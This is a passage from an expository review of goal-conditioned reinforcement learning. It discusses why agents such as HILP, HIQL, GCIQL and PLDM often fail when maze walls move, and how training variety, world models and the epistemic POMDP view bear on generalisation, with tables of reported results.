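The first premise, V\*(s, g) = γ^d(s, g), is exact when the environment has no randomness. The second is easy to check by counting steps. The other two are claims about what networks learn, and the evidence for them is more mixed.

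### What a moved door changes

The two-room grid has nine journeys from a cell in the left column to a cell in the right column. The table gives the number of steps for each journey, first in layout A, where the door is at the top, and then in layout B, where it is at the bottom.

| From | To top right | To middle right | To G (bottom right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 2 → 6 | 3 → 5 | 4 → 4 |
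| Middle left | 3 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 5 → 3 |
| S (bottom left) | 4 → 4 | 5 → 3 | 6 → 2 |

Six of the nine distances change, while distances within a column stay the same. However, all nine journeys need a different first move. From middle left to middle right, for example, the distance is 4 in both layouts, but the agent has to set off upwards in A and downwards in B. An agent chooses its move by comparing the distances from neighbouring cells, so a correct distance for its own cell doesn't help if the neighbours' distances are out of date.

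### HILP, step by step

HILP is the clearest case of the argument, because it makes the distances explicit and then derives all its behaviour from them. Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, designed it to learn reusable skills from recordings without rewards. It first learns an embedding φ in which straight-line distance equals temporal distance:

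‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ = d(s, g).

HILP trains φ by treating −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ as the value V(s, g) of a task with a reward of −1 per step. For each recorded step from s to s′ and each relabelled goal g, it moves V(s, g) towards the temporal-difference target −1 + γV(s′, g). As in GCIQL, the regression is asymmetric, so the learned distances tend to reflect the fastest recorded routes.

An exact match is often impossible. Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, so it can't match journeys that take longer one way than the other. Some layouts don't fit even when every journey takes equally long both ways. In a square of four open cells, for example, diagonally opposite cells are two steps apart, and each of the other two cells is one step from both. In a straight-line geometry, those other two cells would both have to lie at the midpoint of the diagonal, although they are also two steps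 apart. Discounting also compresses long journeys, so at γ = 0.99 a goal 200 steps away has a value of about −87 rather than −200. Park and colleagues therefore describe φ as the best available approximation.

HILP then trains a policy π(a | s, z), where z is a vector of length 1 that picks out a direction in the embedding. The reward for a step is

r(s, z, s′) = ⟨φ(s′) − φ(s), z⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, here the distance the step covered in direction z. Each z defines a skill, and an ordinary offline algorithm trains all the skills at once on randomly drawn directions. To reach a goal, the agent points z from its current position in the embedding towards the goal's:

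z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖.

If we ignore the discount and add up this reward over a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and leave ⟨φ(last state) − φ(first state), z⟩. For a given starting state, a skill's total reward therefore depends only on where it ends up in the embedding, not on the physical direction it travels. The best way to earn that reward is to follow whatever route the training walls allow.

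In layout A, the seven free cells form a single corridor bent into an upside-down U. Straightening the corridor into a line gives an exact embedding with one number per cell. The correct numbers for layout B are shown alongside.

```
Embedding of A     Embedding of B

2 3 4              0 # 6
1 # 5              1 # 5
0 # 6              2 3 4
```

Because φ assigns one number to each cell, there are only two skills, +1 and −1. After training in layout A, skill +1 moves the agent up in the left room, right along the top and down in the right room, so neither skill moves it right everywhere. If this agent starts at S in layout B with goal G, it computes φ(G) − φ(S) = 6 − 0, selects +1 and heads for the old door, which is now a wall.

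Park and colleagues prove that the directional policy is optimal if 4ε + δ < 1, where ε is the largest error in any embedded distance and δ bounds the error in the movements. The guarantee therefore requires every embedded distance to be accurate to within a quarter of a step. After the door moves, the embedded distance between S and G is 6 steps but the true distance is 2, an error of 4 steps.

HILP works in its training maze because it stores the maze's layout. Park and colleagues plotted the embeddings it learned in a large Ant maze. With two numbers per state, the embedding captured the global layout, and with 32 it reproduced the layout accurately. Agents generally reached goals more often when the embedded distances had smaller errors. These plots are good evidence for the third premise, at least for HILP.

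Park and colleagues also added a planner, which samples recorded states, picks the one closest to the midpoint between the agent and the goal in the embedding, and sends the agent there first. It can repeat the halving to find a closer waypoint. In an even larger Ant maze, the planner raised success from about 22 per cent to between 51 and 59 per cent, depending on the recordings, compared with about 41 per cent for goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning. But the planner relies on the same stored distances as the skills, so on the way from S to G it would choose the cell numbered 3 in the embedding of A, which is the old door.

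Park and colleagues call HILP zero-shot because it handles new goals and new reward functions without retraining. They assume the states and dynamics stay the same and leave transfer to other environments for future work.

### Whether the skills inherit the layout

Abbasfar and colleagues tested the fourth premise by isolating HILP's skills. They trained the skills in one large Ant maze, froze them, and let a new high-level controller learn by trial and error to combine them in unseen mazes. The skills succeeded 45 per cent of the time there, compared with 72 per cent on new tasks in an unchanged layout.

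A skill can become tied to one layout through the policy's input as well as through the embedding. HILP's policy receives the full state, including the Ant's coordinates, so it can learn to turn at a particular spot whatever reward it is trained on. Abbasfar and colleagues replaced the embedding with one trained, using bisimulation, so that the same sequence of actions produces much the same displacement wherever the Ant performs it. Success in new mazes fell to 25 per cent. It rose to 84 per cent only when they also restricted the policy's input to features that affect how the Ant moves.

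The skills' success also depends on the recordings they are learned from. HILP's skills succeeded 93 per cent of the time in new mazes when learned from recordings of nearly random wandering, compared with 52 per cent for Abbasfar and colleagues' own method on the same data. This doesn't follow from the four premises, because an embedding that matches temporal distances should store the walls whichever recordings it learns from. Perhaps wandering data shows the Ant moving in every direction from every place, so the skills depend less on the usual routes. In all these tests the controller practised in the new maze, so the scores measure whether the skills are useful to it there, not whether an agent could find its way without practice.

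The same concern applies outside mazes. Abbasfar and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a kitchen robot that learns to move a kettle only while the microwave door is closed. With the door open, the same skill might produce quite different behavior, although the door has nothing to do with the kettle.

### Networks that receive a map

HILP's embedding takes only a state as input, so it must give the same distance between S and G in both layouts. Because of this restriction, an embedding that learns layout-dependent distances also stores the layout. A network that also received a map could output a distance of 6 for layout A and 2 for layout B.

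The rule for calculating temporal distance, d(s, g) = 1 + min over a of d(s′, g), is the same in every maze, so a network that learned the rule could apply it in mazes with unfamiliar walls. But a network trained in a single maze can memorise that maze's distances instead. The argument that learned distances don't transfer is strongest for agents that receive no map or have trained in only one layout.

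### Local distances and a reflected maze

Most short distances stay the same when the layout changes. In layout A, six pairs of cells are one step apart, and the four pairs that don't involve the door are still one step apart in B. In larger rooms, the unchanged share would be bigger. A representation trained only on short stretches of experience should therefore transfer better than one that has to match distances across the whole maze.

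Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained a representation of this kind. Every c steps, their agent's high-level policy sets a subgoal, a point in a two-dimensional representation space. They trained the representation on windows of c steps. For each window, a second network takes the starting state and the next c actions and outputs a point. Training pulls the representations of the states that followed towards this point and pushes those of randomly chosen states away from it.

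In a U-shaped corridor, the learned representation came close to the Ant's x and y coordinates, even when the Ant received a small top-down image instead of its coordinates. The representation kept the corridor's bend, which an embedding of temporal distances would straighten out. These coordinates mean the same thing wherever the walls are, but they contain no information about how to get around a wall.

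Nachum and colleagues then froze the representation and reused it in a reflected version of the maze, with the U facing a different way, and in a task where the Ant has to push a block aside. They report good performance in both. However, they trained a new two-level policy in each environment, which had to learn the routes there, so this was not zero-shot transfer. The result shows that a representation learned in one maze can support learning in another.

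### How the description of the goal matters

A goal description can also vary in how closely it is tied to one maze. In an early test, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (*InfoBot*, 2019) trained agents on 6×6 mazes and tested them on 11×11 mazes with dead ends and branching paths. The agents saw only a small window around themselves and received a reward only at the goal.

| Agent | Success in 11×11 mazes |
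| --- | --- |
| Actor-critic (a standard policy-learning method) | 5% |
| Goal-conditioned, goal given as a top-down image | 7% |
| Goal-conditioned, goal given as relative distance | 15% |
| InfoBot, goal given as relative distance | 64% |

Relative distance means the same thing in a maze of any size, while a top-down image of an 11×11 maze looks unlike anything from training. This may explain why the success rate doubled, but the increase was 8 percentage points, and the averages come from only three training runs.

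The larger jump came from making the agent use the goal less. InfoBot maximises

E[reward] − β I(A; G | S),

where I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between action and goal, a measure of how much the action depends on the goal once the state is known, and β sets the size of the penalty. The agent therefore learns default behaviour that suits many goals, and departs from it only where the goal makes a real difference, such as at a junction. To calculate the penalty, InfoBot passes the goal through an encoder and charges the agent for how far the encoder's output departs from a fixed random distribution.

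Goyal and colleagues tested whether the penalty was responsible in a related task, where the agent searches nine connected rooms for an object. When the rooms were larger than those in training, InfoBot succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the same network without the penalty and 56 per cent for an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. In another task, a chain of rooms in random orientations, the agent had learned to follow the wall. Wall-following requires only the ability to detect a nearby wall, not distances or a map. It can work in a new maze because it doesn't use the features that differ between mazes, but the route can be very long.

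### Recent goal representations

Most newer work goes in the opposite direction and puts more information about distances into the goal. In *Dual Goal Representations* (2025), Park, Mann and Levine represent a goal by its temporal distances from all other states. With states s₁ to s_K, the representation is the list

[d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …, d(s_K, g)].

They prove that this list contains enough information for an optimal policy and that it ignores irrelevant noise in the observations, since two pictures of the same underlying state have the same distances from all other states. For large environments, they train a value function of the form ψ(s)·φ(g), the inner product of a state vector and a goal vector, and give φ(g) to a separately trained policy in place of the goal itself.

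Across 13 OGBench tasks without images, this representation raised the average success of policies trained with GCIVL from 34 to 41 per cent, while the best of four rival representations reached 35 per cent. In seven image-based tasks, it matched or beat every alternative in five and scored zero in the other two, which were puzzles. None of the experiments changed a layout. The only test of unfamiliar inputs added random noise to the goals, and success fell less than it did for an agent that received the raw goals.

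The definition implies that a goal's representation should change with the layout. The distances to G from the left column, from top to bottom, are 4, 5 and 6 in layout A and 4, 3 and 2 in layout B. Recomputing these distances in B would give a goal input that shows where the door is. The trained network φ(g) can't provide this information because its only input is the goal, so it outputs the same vector in both layouts.

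It is also unclear whether the policy uses these distances at all. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, replaced the learned vector with exact distances from up to 256 landmark states, which they calculated from the map of each OGBench maze. GCIVL averaged 48 per cent success over five tasks with exact distances and 51 per cent with learned ones. They then added noise to the distances from far-off states until the vector ranked distant goals partly in reverse order. In the large Ant maze, success fell by about 6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

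In the most extreme version, each goal cell was represented by a fixed list of random numbers with no information about distances or walls. The success rate in the large Ant maze was 32 per cent, the same as with the learned representation and slightly above the 30 per cent for exact distances. Because the random list only identifies the goal, the agent's knowledge of the routes must have been in the weights of its policy and value networks, which GCIVL trains on the same recordings.

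This weakens the fourth premise for agents like these. An agent can be tied to its training maze even when its goal representation contains no information about the layout. HILP is different because its embedding supplies the reward used to train its skills. The result also makes it doubtful that recalculating the goal vector for a new maze would be enough, since a policy that didn't use the distances during training would probably not use them in the new maze either.

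How the agent represented its own position mattered far more. When Sakib and colleagues attached random codes to the agent's current cell, success in the large Ant maze was about 40 percentage points higher than with similar codes on the goal. They then developed a version that needs no map, which passes the agent's x and y coordinates through fixed sine and cosine waves with random frequencies. Together with the learned goal representation, this raised GCIVL's success from 32 to 84 per cent. The waves give nearby places more distinct inputs, which presumably makes it easier for the network to learn a different action for each.

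The same effect may explain an earlier result that seemed to favour exact distances. Park, Mann and Levine found that exact distances helped an agent solve Lights Out puzzles, but they used those distances to represent both the goal and the current state.

Sakib and colleagues' gains did not extend to the point mazes or to robot manipulation, and they tested the agents only in the mazes the recordings came from. Giving each place a distinct code might even make transfer worse, because the agent can more easily memorise which way to turn there.

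## Measured success on unseen layouts, and the effect of more training environments

Most of the experiments so far tested agents in the maze where their data was collected, or let a new controller practise in the new maze. Three recent comparisons tested agents in mazes with moved walls, without practice, and measured how often they reached their goals. The results seem to contradict each other. Agents without a planner mostly fail in the first comparison, but the best of them succeeds on 88 per cent of the shortest journeys in the second. In the third, a single method's success rate ranges from 0.3 to 99.7 per cent, depending on the body it controls and the data it learned from.

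### From five to forty training mazes

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on small random mazes. Five are model-free (GCBC, GCIQL, HIQL, CRL and HILP). The sixth, PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model), learns a latent world model and uses it to search for actions predicted to lead towards the goal.

Each maze is a 4×4 grid of cells inside an outer wall. Between half and three quarters of the cells are open, and all the open cells are connected. The agent is a point that can accelerate in any direction. It receives its own velocity and a 64×64-pixel overhead image of the maze, so every method has the wall layout as input in both training and testing.

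Sobal and colleagues recorded four datasets of random movement, covering 5, 10, 20 and 40 mazes. Each dataset has a million steps, so the number of trajectories per maze falls from 2,000 to 250 as the number of mazes rises. The test used 40 new mazes, with one journey in each between a start and goal at least three cells apart.

PLDM reached goals in the new mazes even after training on only five, but none of the model-free methods did so reliably. In a single fixed maze, GCIQL, HIQL and HILP succeeded 100 per cent of the time, PLDM 99 per cent, CRL 98 and GCBC 97. The difficulty of steering a point from an image therefore can't explain the model-free methods' failures in new mazes.

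For the agents trained on five mazes, Sobal and colleagues also grouped the test mazes by how many cells would have to change from wall to open space, or the reverse, to match the nearest training maze. Every method except PLDM did worse as this number grew. Each group contained only five mazes with five journeys each, so the overall trend is more reliable than the result for any one group.

PLDM differs from the other methods in its network as well as its planner, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefits of the two. For the mazes, it encodes the picture and predicts what comes next using a small network that applies the same local filters to every part of the picture. If such a network learns in one corner that a wall stops movement, it will tend to predict the same in the other corners. PLDM's planning is also slow. In a simpler environment, it needed 13.4 seconds for a 200-step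 episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL.

### Stitching without layout transfer

Sobal and colleagues also ran tests in which the walls never moved. A wall with one door separates two rooms, and the agent has 200 steps to reach a goal in the other room. In the good recordings, about 35 per cent of the trajectories pass through the door. In a second set of recordings of the same size, no trajectory leaves the room it starts in.

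| Method | Good recordings | No trajectory passes through the door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
| GCBC | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM | 80% | 34% |

HILP crossed between the rooms every time without having seen a crossing in training, but it failed in the new mazes. PLDM succeeded only 34 per cent of the time on the room-crossing task, yet it was the only method that coped with new mazes. Stitching and layout transfer are evidently different abilities, so a high score for one is poor evidence of the other.

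HILP's embedding may explain both of its results. Trajectories in either room can come close to the doorway, where pictures taken just left and just right of the opening look almost the same. The two halves of the embedding probably join there, but its distances are correct only for the wall layout used in training.

Other changes to the recordings produced a similar ranking. Sobal and colleagues cut the trajectories from 91 steps to 16, although the hardest journey takes about 90. The four goal-conditioned methods (GCBC, GCIQL, HIQL and CRL) then failed, while HILP still performed well. Recordings of purely random movement, which on average stayed within about 10 pixels instead of 28, also hurt those four most. PLDM needed the least data and succeeded almost half the time after training on a few thousand steps.

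Another test in the same two rooms used a new type of task, avoiding a pursuer for 100 steps. HILP can do this without retraining by reversing the direction of its skill, and PLDM by maximising the predicted distance instead of minimising it. PLDM escaped more effectively. The four goal-conditioned methods could not be used for this task because they can only head for a goal.

### Twenty-five training mazes and longer journeys

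Model-free methods did much better in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which uses larger mazes of the same kind, with 8×8 cells inside the outer wall. The agent is again a point that sees the maze from above. Each method was trained on recordings of random movement in 25 mazes, five million steps in total, and tested on 20 new ones. The comparison includes a hierarchical version of PLDM, in which a second world model predicts further ahead and supplies subgoals.

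| Method | 5 to 8 cells to the goal | 9 to 12 cells | 13 to 16 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HILP | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| GCIQL | 85% | 40% | 33% |
| HIQL | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| PLDM | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| PLDM, hierarchical | 100% | 95% | 83% |

HIQL's 88 per cent is the clearest evidence in these comparisons that a policy can learn to navigate unfamiliar wall layouts from a picture, without planning at test time. One likely reason it improved on the earlier test is that it had more data. Its training data combined variety with thorough coverage, with 200,000 steps from each of 25 mazes. Sobal and colleagues' datasets had either 40 mazes with only 25,000 steps each or five mazes with 200,000 steps each.

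HILP performed worst, although its embedding also receives the whole picture, including the walls, and so could have learned different distances for each maze. It seems to have learned these distances poorly, perhaps because one straight-line geometry has to fit 25 layouts at once.

All the methods did worse on longer journeys, but the new walls may not be the cause, since distant goals are also harder to reach in familiar mazes. In the table, HIQL scores slightly higher than flat PLDM (the version without a hierarchy) at the longest distance, by 48 per cent to 44. But another comparison in the same paper gives flat PLDM 63 per cent at that distance, so the order is uncertain. The researchers tuned the model-free methods separately for each distance, and also varied the planners' settings by distance. An agent that used the same settings for every distance might do worse.

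### One training maze, with samples of the new one

Abbasfar and colleagues trained agents in a single OGBench maze and tested them in five randomly generated mazes without any practice there. The policies receive the agent's state but no information about the walls.

Information about the new maze comes from 50,000 states sampled from recordings made there. For most methods, a planner links each state to its nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path to the goal through these links, and gives the policy a subgoal a short way along that path. HILP uses its own midpoint planner.

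The last column shows Abbasfar and colleagues' own bisimulation-based skills.

| Body, maze size, recordings | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL | HILP | Own method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point, medium, navigate | 89% | 91% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Point, large, navigate | 72% | 80% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 42% |
| Point, medium, stitch | 99% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| Point, large, stitch | 100% | 80% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 53% |
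| Ant, medium, navigate | 6% | 0% | 29% | 5% | 18% | 76% |
| Ant, large, navigate | 0% | 0% | 14% | 2% | 1% | 66% |
| Ant, medium, stitch | 8% | 0% | 3% | 9% | 17% | 69% |
| Ant, large, stitch | 9% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 3% | 55% |
| Ant, medium, explore | 58% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Ant, large, explore | 14% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 13% | 70% |

GCIQL's success rate with the point agent is between 72 and 99.7 per cent. The planner has already found a route around the walls, so the policy only has to move towards a nearby subgoal. Abbasfar and colleagues attribute the success of GCIQL and QRL here to the point's simple state, since two coordinates are enough to plan with.

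Two of the Ant's states can be close together in the maze but far apart in posture, or the reverse. A planner that links states with similar raw values may therefore produce a chain of subgoals the Ant can't follow. The baselines planned over these raw states, whereas Abbasfar and colleagues' method planned in a learned embedding. QRL's near-zero scores with the Ant could come from a bad chain of subgoals, a policy tied to the training maze, or both.

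HIQL's failure with the point is more informative, because the point has no posture that could explain it. HIQL succeeded 88 per cent of the time in the medium training maze with navigate data, but never in the new medium mazes, although GCIQL succeeded there with the same kind of planner. HIQL had probably learned something specific to the training maze that made it fail even when given a correct subgoal.

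GCIQL, by contrast, did better in the new mazes than in its training maze. With stitch data in the large point maze, it scored 34 per cent in the training maze and 99.7 per cent in the new layouts. The likely reason is that it had a planner in the new layouts but not in the training maze. Abbasfar and colleagues' training-maze scores for the medium Ant maze, 95 per cent for HIQL and 96 per cent for CRL, are almost the same as those in OGBench, where neither method had an added planner, so the baselines probably had no planner in the training maze either.

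Abbasfar and colleagues' method did best in all six Ant settings, but did worse than GCIQL and QRL in all four point settings. Its success rate averaged 52 per cent in the new mazes, compared with 66 per cent in the training mazes.

### Why the results differ

The tests differ in what the agents trained on, what they could find out about the new maze, and how much they relied on a planner.

| | Sobal and colleagues | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Abbasfar and colleagues |
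| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training mazes | 5 to 40 | 25 | 1 |
| Information about the new walls | Picture from above | Picture from above | Sampled states, used by the planner |
| Body | Point | Point | Point or Ant |
| Methods with a planner | PLDM | Both versions of PLDM | All |

An agent trained in one maze does not need a picture of the walls. In 25 mazes, the same position and goal often call for different moves, and only the picture shows which move is right. Extra mazes would help Abbasfar and colleagues' policies much less, because those policies do not see the walls and rely on the planner for the route.

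GCIQL can succeed with a planner by reaching nearby subgoals in unfamiliar places, but without one it has to work out the route itself from the positions of the walls. Its 99.7 per cent success rate in one experiment is therefore compatible with its failure in Sobal and colleagues' mazes. With the Ant, the policy can also choose the right direction and still fail to walk there.

### The case that agents mostly lack variety

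These results are compatible with the simple explanation that agents fail in new layouts mainly because researchers have trained them in too few. An agent can earn full reward in a single maze by memorising the way to every goal, so its failure in a second maze may be weak evidence about the learning algorithm. As the number of mazes grows, memorising each one becomes harder, while a rule for finding a route from the positions of the walls works in all of them.

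The early evidence came from video games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels of the platform game CoinRun. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and noticeably even with 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels.

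The three maze comparisons trained model-free agents on at most 40 mazes, which is very few by these standards. They therefore cannot show that such agents would fail after training on thousands.

Procgen's agents pursue the same objective in every level of a game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team varied the goals as well. Their simulated 3D environment, XLand, gives the agent a description of its goal, built from relations such as one object being near another. Agents in the final generation each trained for 200 billion steps, on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The team then tested the agents on goals excluded from training. They earned at least some reward on nearly all the test tasks that a person could solve, though earning some reward doesn't mean an agent can reliably achieve the goal.

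In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics tasks. The agent controls motors and thrusters to make one shape touch another without touching a forbidden one. It could solve some levels designed by people without training on them. These levels are a harder test than new samples from the generator because people design them with a purpose in mind. However, the shapes, joints, physical laws and objective were the same as in training.

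### Variety within the training layouts

Training on many layouts may not be enough if the agent sees only a small part of each. Suppose an agent sees the walls of the two-room grid and trains in both layouts, but always starts at the top left in layout A and the bottom left in layout B, so the door is always in its starting row. The rule "go right until you reach the right column, then go down" solves every training episode without using the position of the door. But if the agent starts at the bottom left in layout A, it walks into the wall. To avoid this, the agent needs to train from both starting points in both layouts, so that the correct direction depends on where the door is.

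Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested varied training situations in a small grid with four rooms. The agent sees the walls, its own position and direction, and the goal. It trained from 40 fixed starting situations, which differed in doorway layout and in the positions of the agent and goal.

The agents were deep Q-networks, which explored by taking random actions with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.01. Weltevrede and colleagues varied the length of this decline from the first 50,000 training steps to all 500,000. They also made the replay memory large enough to keep every step, so longer exploration always gave the agent more varied data to learn from.

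One test changed only the agent's starting position and direction. These situations are "reachable" because the agent could have got into them during training. A harder test also moved the doorways to an arrangement that never occurred in training, which the agent couldn't have reached because it can't move walls. Longer exploration hardly affected the training score but raised the score in both tests. The gain in the first test could have come from the agent encountering those situations while exploring and learning what to do in them. This can't explain the gain on the new layouts, so exploration must have changed how the network responds to wall layouts that weren't in training.

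In another experiment, the agent replayed each recorded state-action pair equally often, instead of replaying common pairs more. Its test scores kept improving over a million steps, while the ordinary agent's began to fall after 500,000 as its memory filled with routine trips.

To locate the benefit within the network, Weltevrede and colleagues froze the early layers and retrained the rest on the narrow range of states that a good policy visits. The agents kept their advantage when the frozen layers included the first one after the image-processing layers. Varied experience had evidently produced a more general encoding of the situation in those layers.

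### Explore-Go

A simple way to add this variety is to make the agent wander before it starts the task. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) begins each episode with an exploration phase of random length. The main agent then starts from wherever this phase ends and learns only from the steps that follow.

The example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting arm and background colour. On the best route in each task, the agent can choose the right move from the colour alone, so it can learn "on this colour, go down" and ignore its position. The ends of the arms connect, so an agent that wanders first will see every colour in every arm across the four tasks, and the colour will no longer predict the right move.

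A standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), was trained with and without the exploration phase. Both versions did about equally well on the training tasks, although the exploring agent learned more slowly. When the layout was familiar and only the background colour was new, the ordinary agent often failed and the exploring agent did significantly better.

The results on Procgen were much weaker. With the usual 200 training levels per game, Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games. It seemed to help in three and to hurt slightly in two.

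Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that the separate exploration agent did not explore well enough. In the three games that seemed to benefit, other objects move by themselves, so the situation changes even if the exploration agent hardly moves. This fits their explanation, but it also means that Explore-Go has so far shown little benefit in complex games where the agent has to find new situations itself.

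A later paper on the method, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), describes the benefit of exploration for unreachable situations as indirect. The agent can't see the new environment by exploring, but it can see the same correct decision in many settings, much as an image classifier learns from altered copies of a photograph. The paper reports better generalisation than the baselines in its experiments, even though the main agent trains on less data. It also conjectures that extra states help most when the agent estimates their value accurately, so filling its memory with random wandering may achieve less.

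### What variety costs and how far it reaches

Training in more environments can be expensive. A program can generate 10,000 game levels for almost nothing, but recording a robot in 10,000 buildings would cost a lot. Even in simulation, XLand's agents needed 200 billion training steps each.

More variety does not always require more data, however. Weltevrede and colleagues used the same number of steps at every level of exploration, and Sobal and colleagues divided the same million steps among 5 to 40 mazes. Someone who can record only a fixed number of steps may do better to visit more places and spend less time in each, at least until each place is covered too thinly. HIQL's success with 200,000 steps in each of 25 mazes suggests that coverage matters too, but no experiment here varies the number of places and the coverage of each separately.

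A second objection is that variety may help only with environments similar to those in training. In most of these experiments, the same program generated the training and test environments. The four-room grids with new doorways and the Procgen test levels are new arrangements of familiar parts. Sobal and colleagues' model-free agents got worse as the test mazes became less like the training ones. Kinetix's human-designed levels are the best evidence that broad training can help with levels that the training program did not generate, but they have the same kinds of parts and the same objective as the training levels.

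Supporters of varied training can argue that an agent shouldn't be expected to cope with a change unlike anything in its experience, and that the remedy is to generate a wider range of training environments. This works if the designer can foresee the kind of change. An agent trained in environments where only the walls move gets no practice with locked doors or slippery floors.

Variety in the training environments also can't explain why methods trained on the same data perform so differently. In Sobal and colleagues' five-maze test, all six methods learned from the same million steps and the same images, yet only PLDM worked reliably with new walls. The model-free agents might have succeeded if trained on thousands of mazes, which PLDM did not need.

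## When the new layout is hidden from the agent

An agent trained in many mazes still has to work out which maze it is in now. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that a limited set of training environments leaves an agent uncertain about the next one, and that standard methods fail partly because they ignore this uncertainty. They argue that better representations can't fully solve the problem because it comes from the training objective.

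### The zookeeper and the repeated guess

In one illustration, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. The map works better in the training zoos because the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly. A robot that maximises its training reward therefore learns to rely on maps, but it has seen too few to be sure of reading a new one correctly. If it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, it would have done better to look through the windows.

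Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees one picture and guesses its category until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. They trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures. When the network misjudged a new picture, it repeated its wrong guess at every step because its input had not changed. Two variants that performed equally well in training did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess, and the other tried the categories in order from most to least likely.

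An agent that can't remember its guesses should choose partly at random. Suppose category y is correct with probability p_y and the agent guesses it with probability π_y. If y is correct, the agent makes 1/π_y − 1 wrong guesses on average, so the expected number of wrong guesses is

Σ_y p_y (1/π_y − 1).

The expected number of wrong guesses is smallest when π_y, the probability of guessing category y, is proportional to the square root of p_y, the probability that y is correct. If two categories have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, the agent should guess them two thirds and one third of the time, which gives 0.8 wrong guesses on average. An agent that eliminates each wrong guess averages 0.2. An agent that always guesses the more likely category never finishes in the 20 per cent of cases where the other is correct.

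### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues describe what an agent faces at test time as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. They start with a prior, P(M), over the environments M that might be the true one. Each M specifies how every possible context behaves, including those outside the training set. The training data D rules out some candidates and leaves a posterior, P(M | D). In the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"), each episode draws one M from the posterior and keeps it fixed, and the agent sees the state s but not M.

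A policy's return in this process is

J(π) = E over M ~ P(M | D) of J_M(π),

where J_M(π) is its return in environment M. Ghosh and colleagues' Proposition 5.1 states that if the true environment came from the prior, J(π) equals the policy's expected return at test time. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best possible policy for generalisation. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so the result is only as good as the prior.

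The best policy in a POMDP generally needs a memory, and it may choose actions that are not the best in any environment the agent might be in. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, the agent is equally likely to be in either of two environments. Staying put earns 0 in both. A second action earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and a third does the reverse. These two actions each average −0.5, so an agent without a memory should stay put, although this is not the best action in either environment. Similarly, *MATE* (2026) includes a maze where the goal is in one of two arms at one end of a corridor, and the agent can find out which arm only at the other end. The best policy is to walk away from both arms first to find out.

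In the two-room grid, suppose that layouts A and B are equally likely and the agent sees only its own position.

| Strategy from S | Steps in A | Steps in B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try right first, then go up if it fails | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Go up first, then come back if the top is blocked | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Know the layout in advance | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If the agent assigns probability q to layout A, trying right first takes 2 + 5q steps on average and going up first takes 7 − q. Trying right first is therefore better unless q is greater than 5/6. Ordinary training in A alone produces a policy that is optimal for q = 1, but it gives no evidence of how often doors move, so the figure of one half has to come from the prior.

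### Whether a better representation would help

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls uncertainty inherent if the task is drawn from several environments, and epistemic if there is one true environment that the agent has too little data to identify. An agent that sees only its position faces inherent uncertainty if the door moves between episodes, because no encoding of its coordinates can reveal where the door is. An agent that receives a picture of the walls but has trained in only a few mazes faces epistemic uncertainty. Training in more mazes would reduce it, and so might local filters like those in PLDM's network. The claim that representations can't remove the uncertainty is therefore strongest when the input doesn't include the layout.

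Changing the agent's input can help when re-encoding the same input can't. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained models to predict the next state in one part of a four-room grid, then tested them in the other parts without further training. Prediction errors rose when the input was the agent's global position and direction, but stayed much more stable when it was the distance to nearby obstacles. They note that some error is unavoidable with position alone, because a position doesn't reveal new obstacles. They also consider the distance input an optimistic case, because it is designed to be insensitive to changes in location.

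### LEEP

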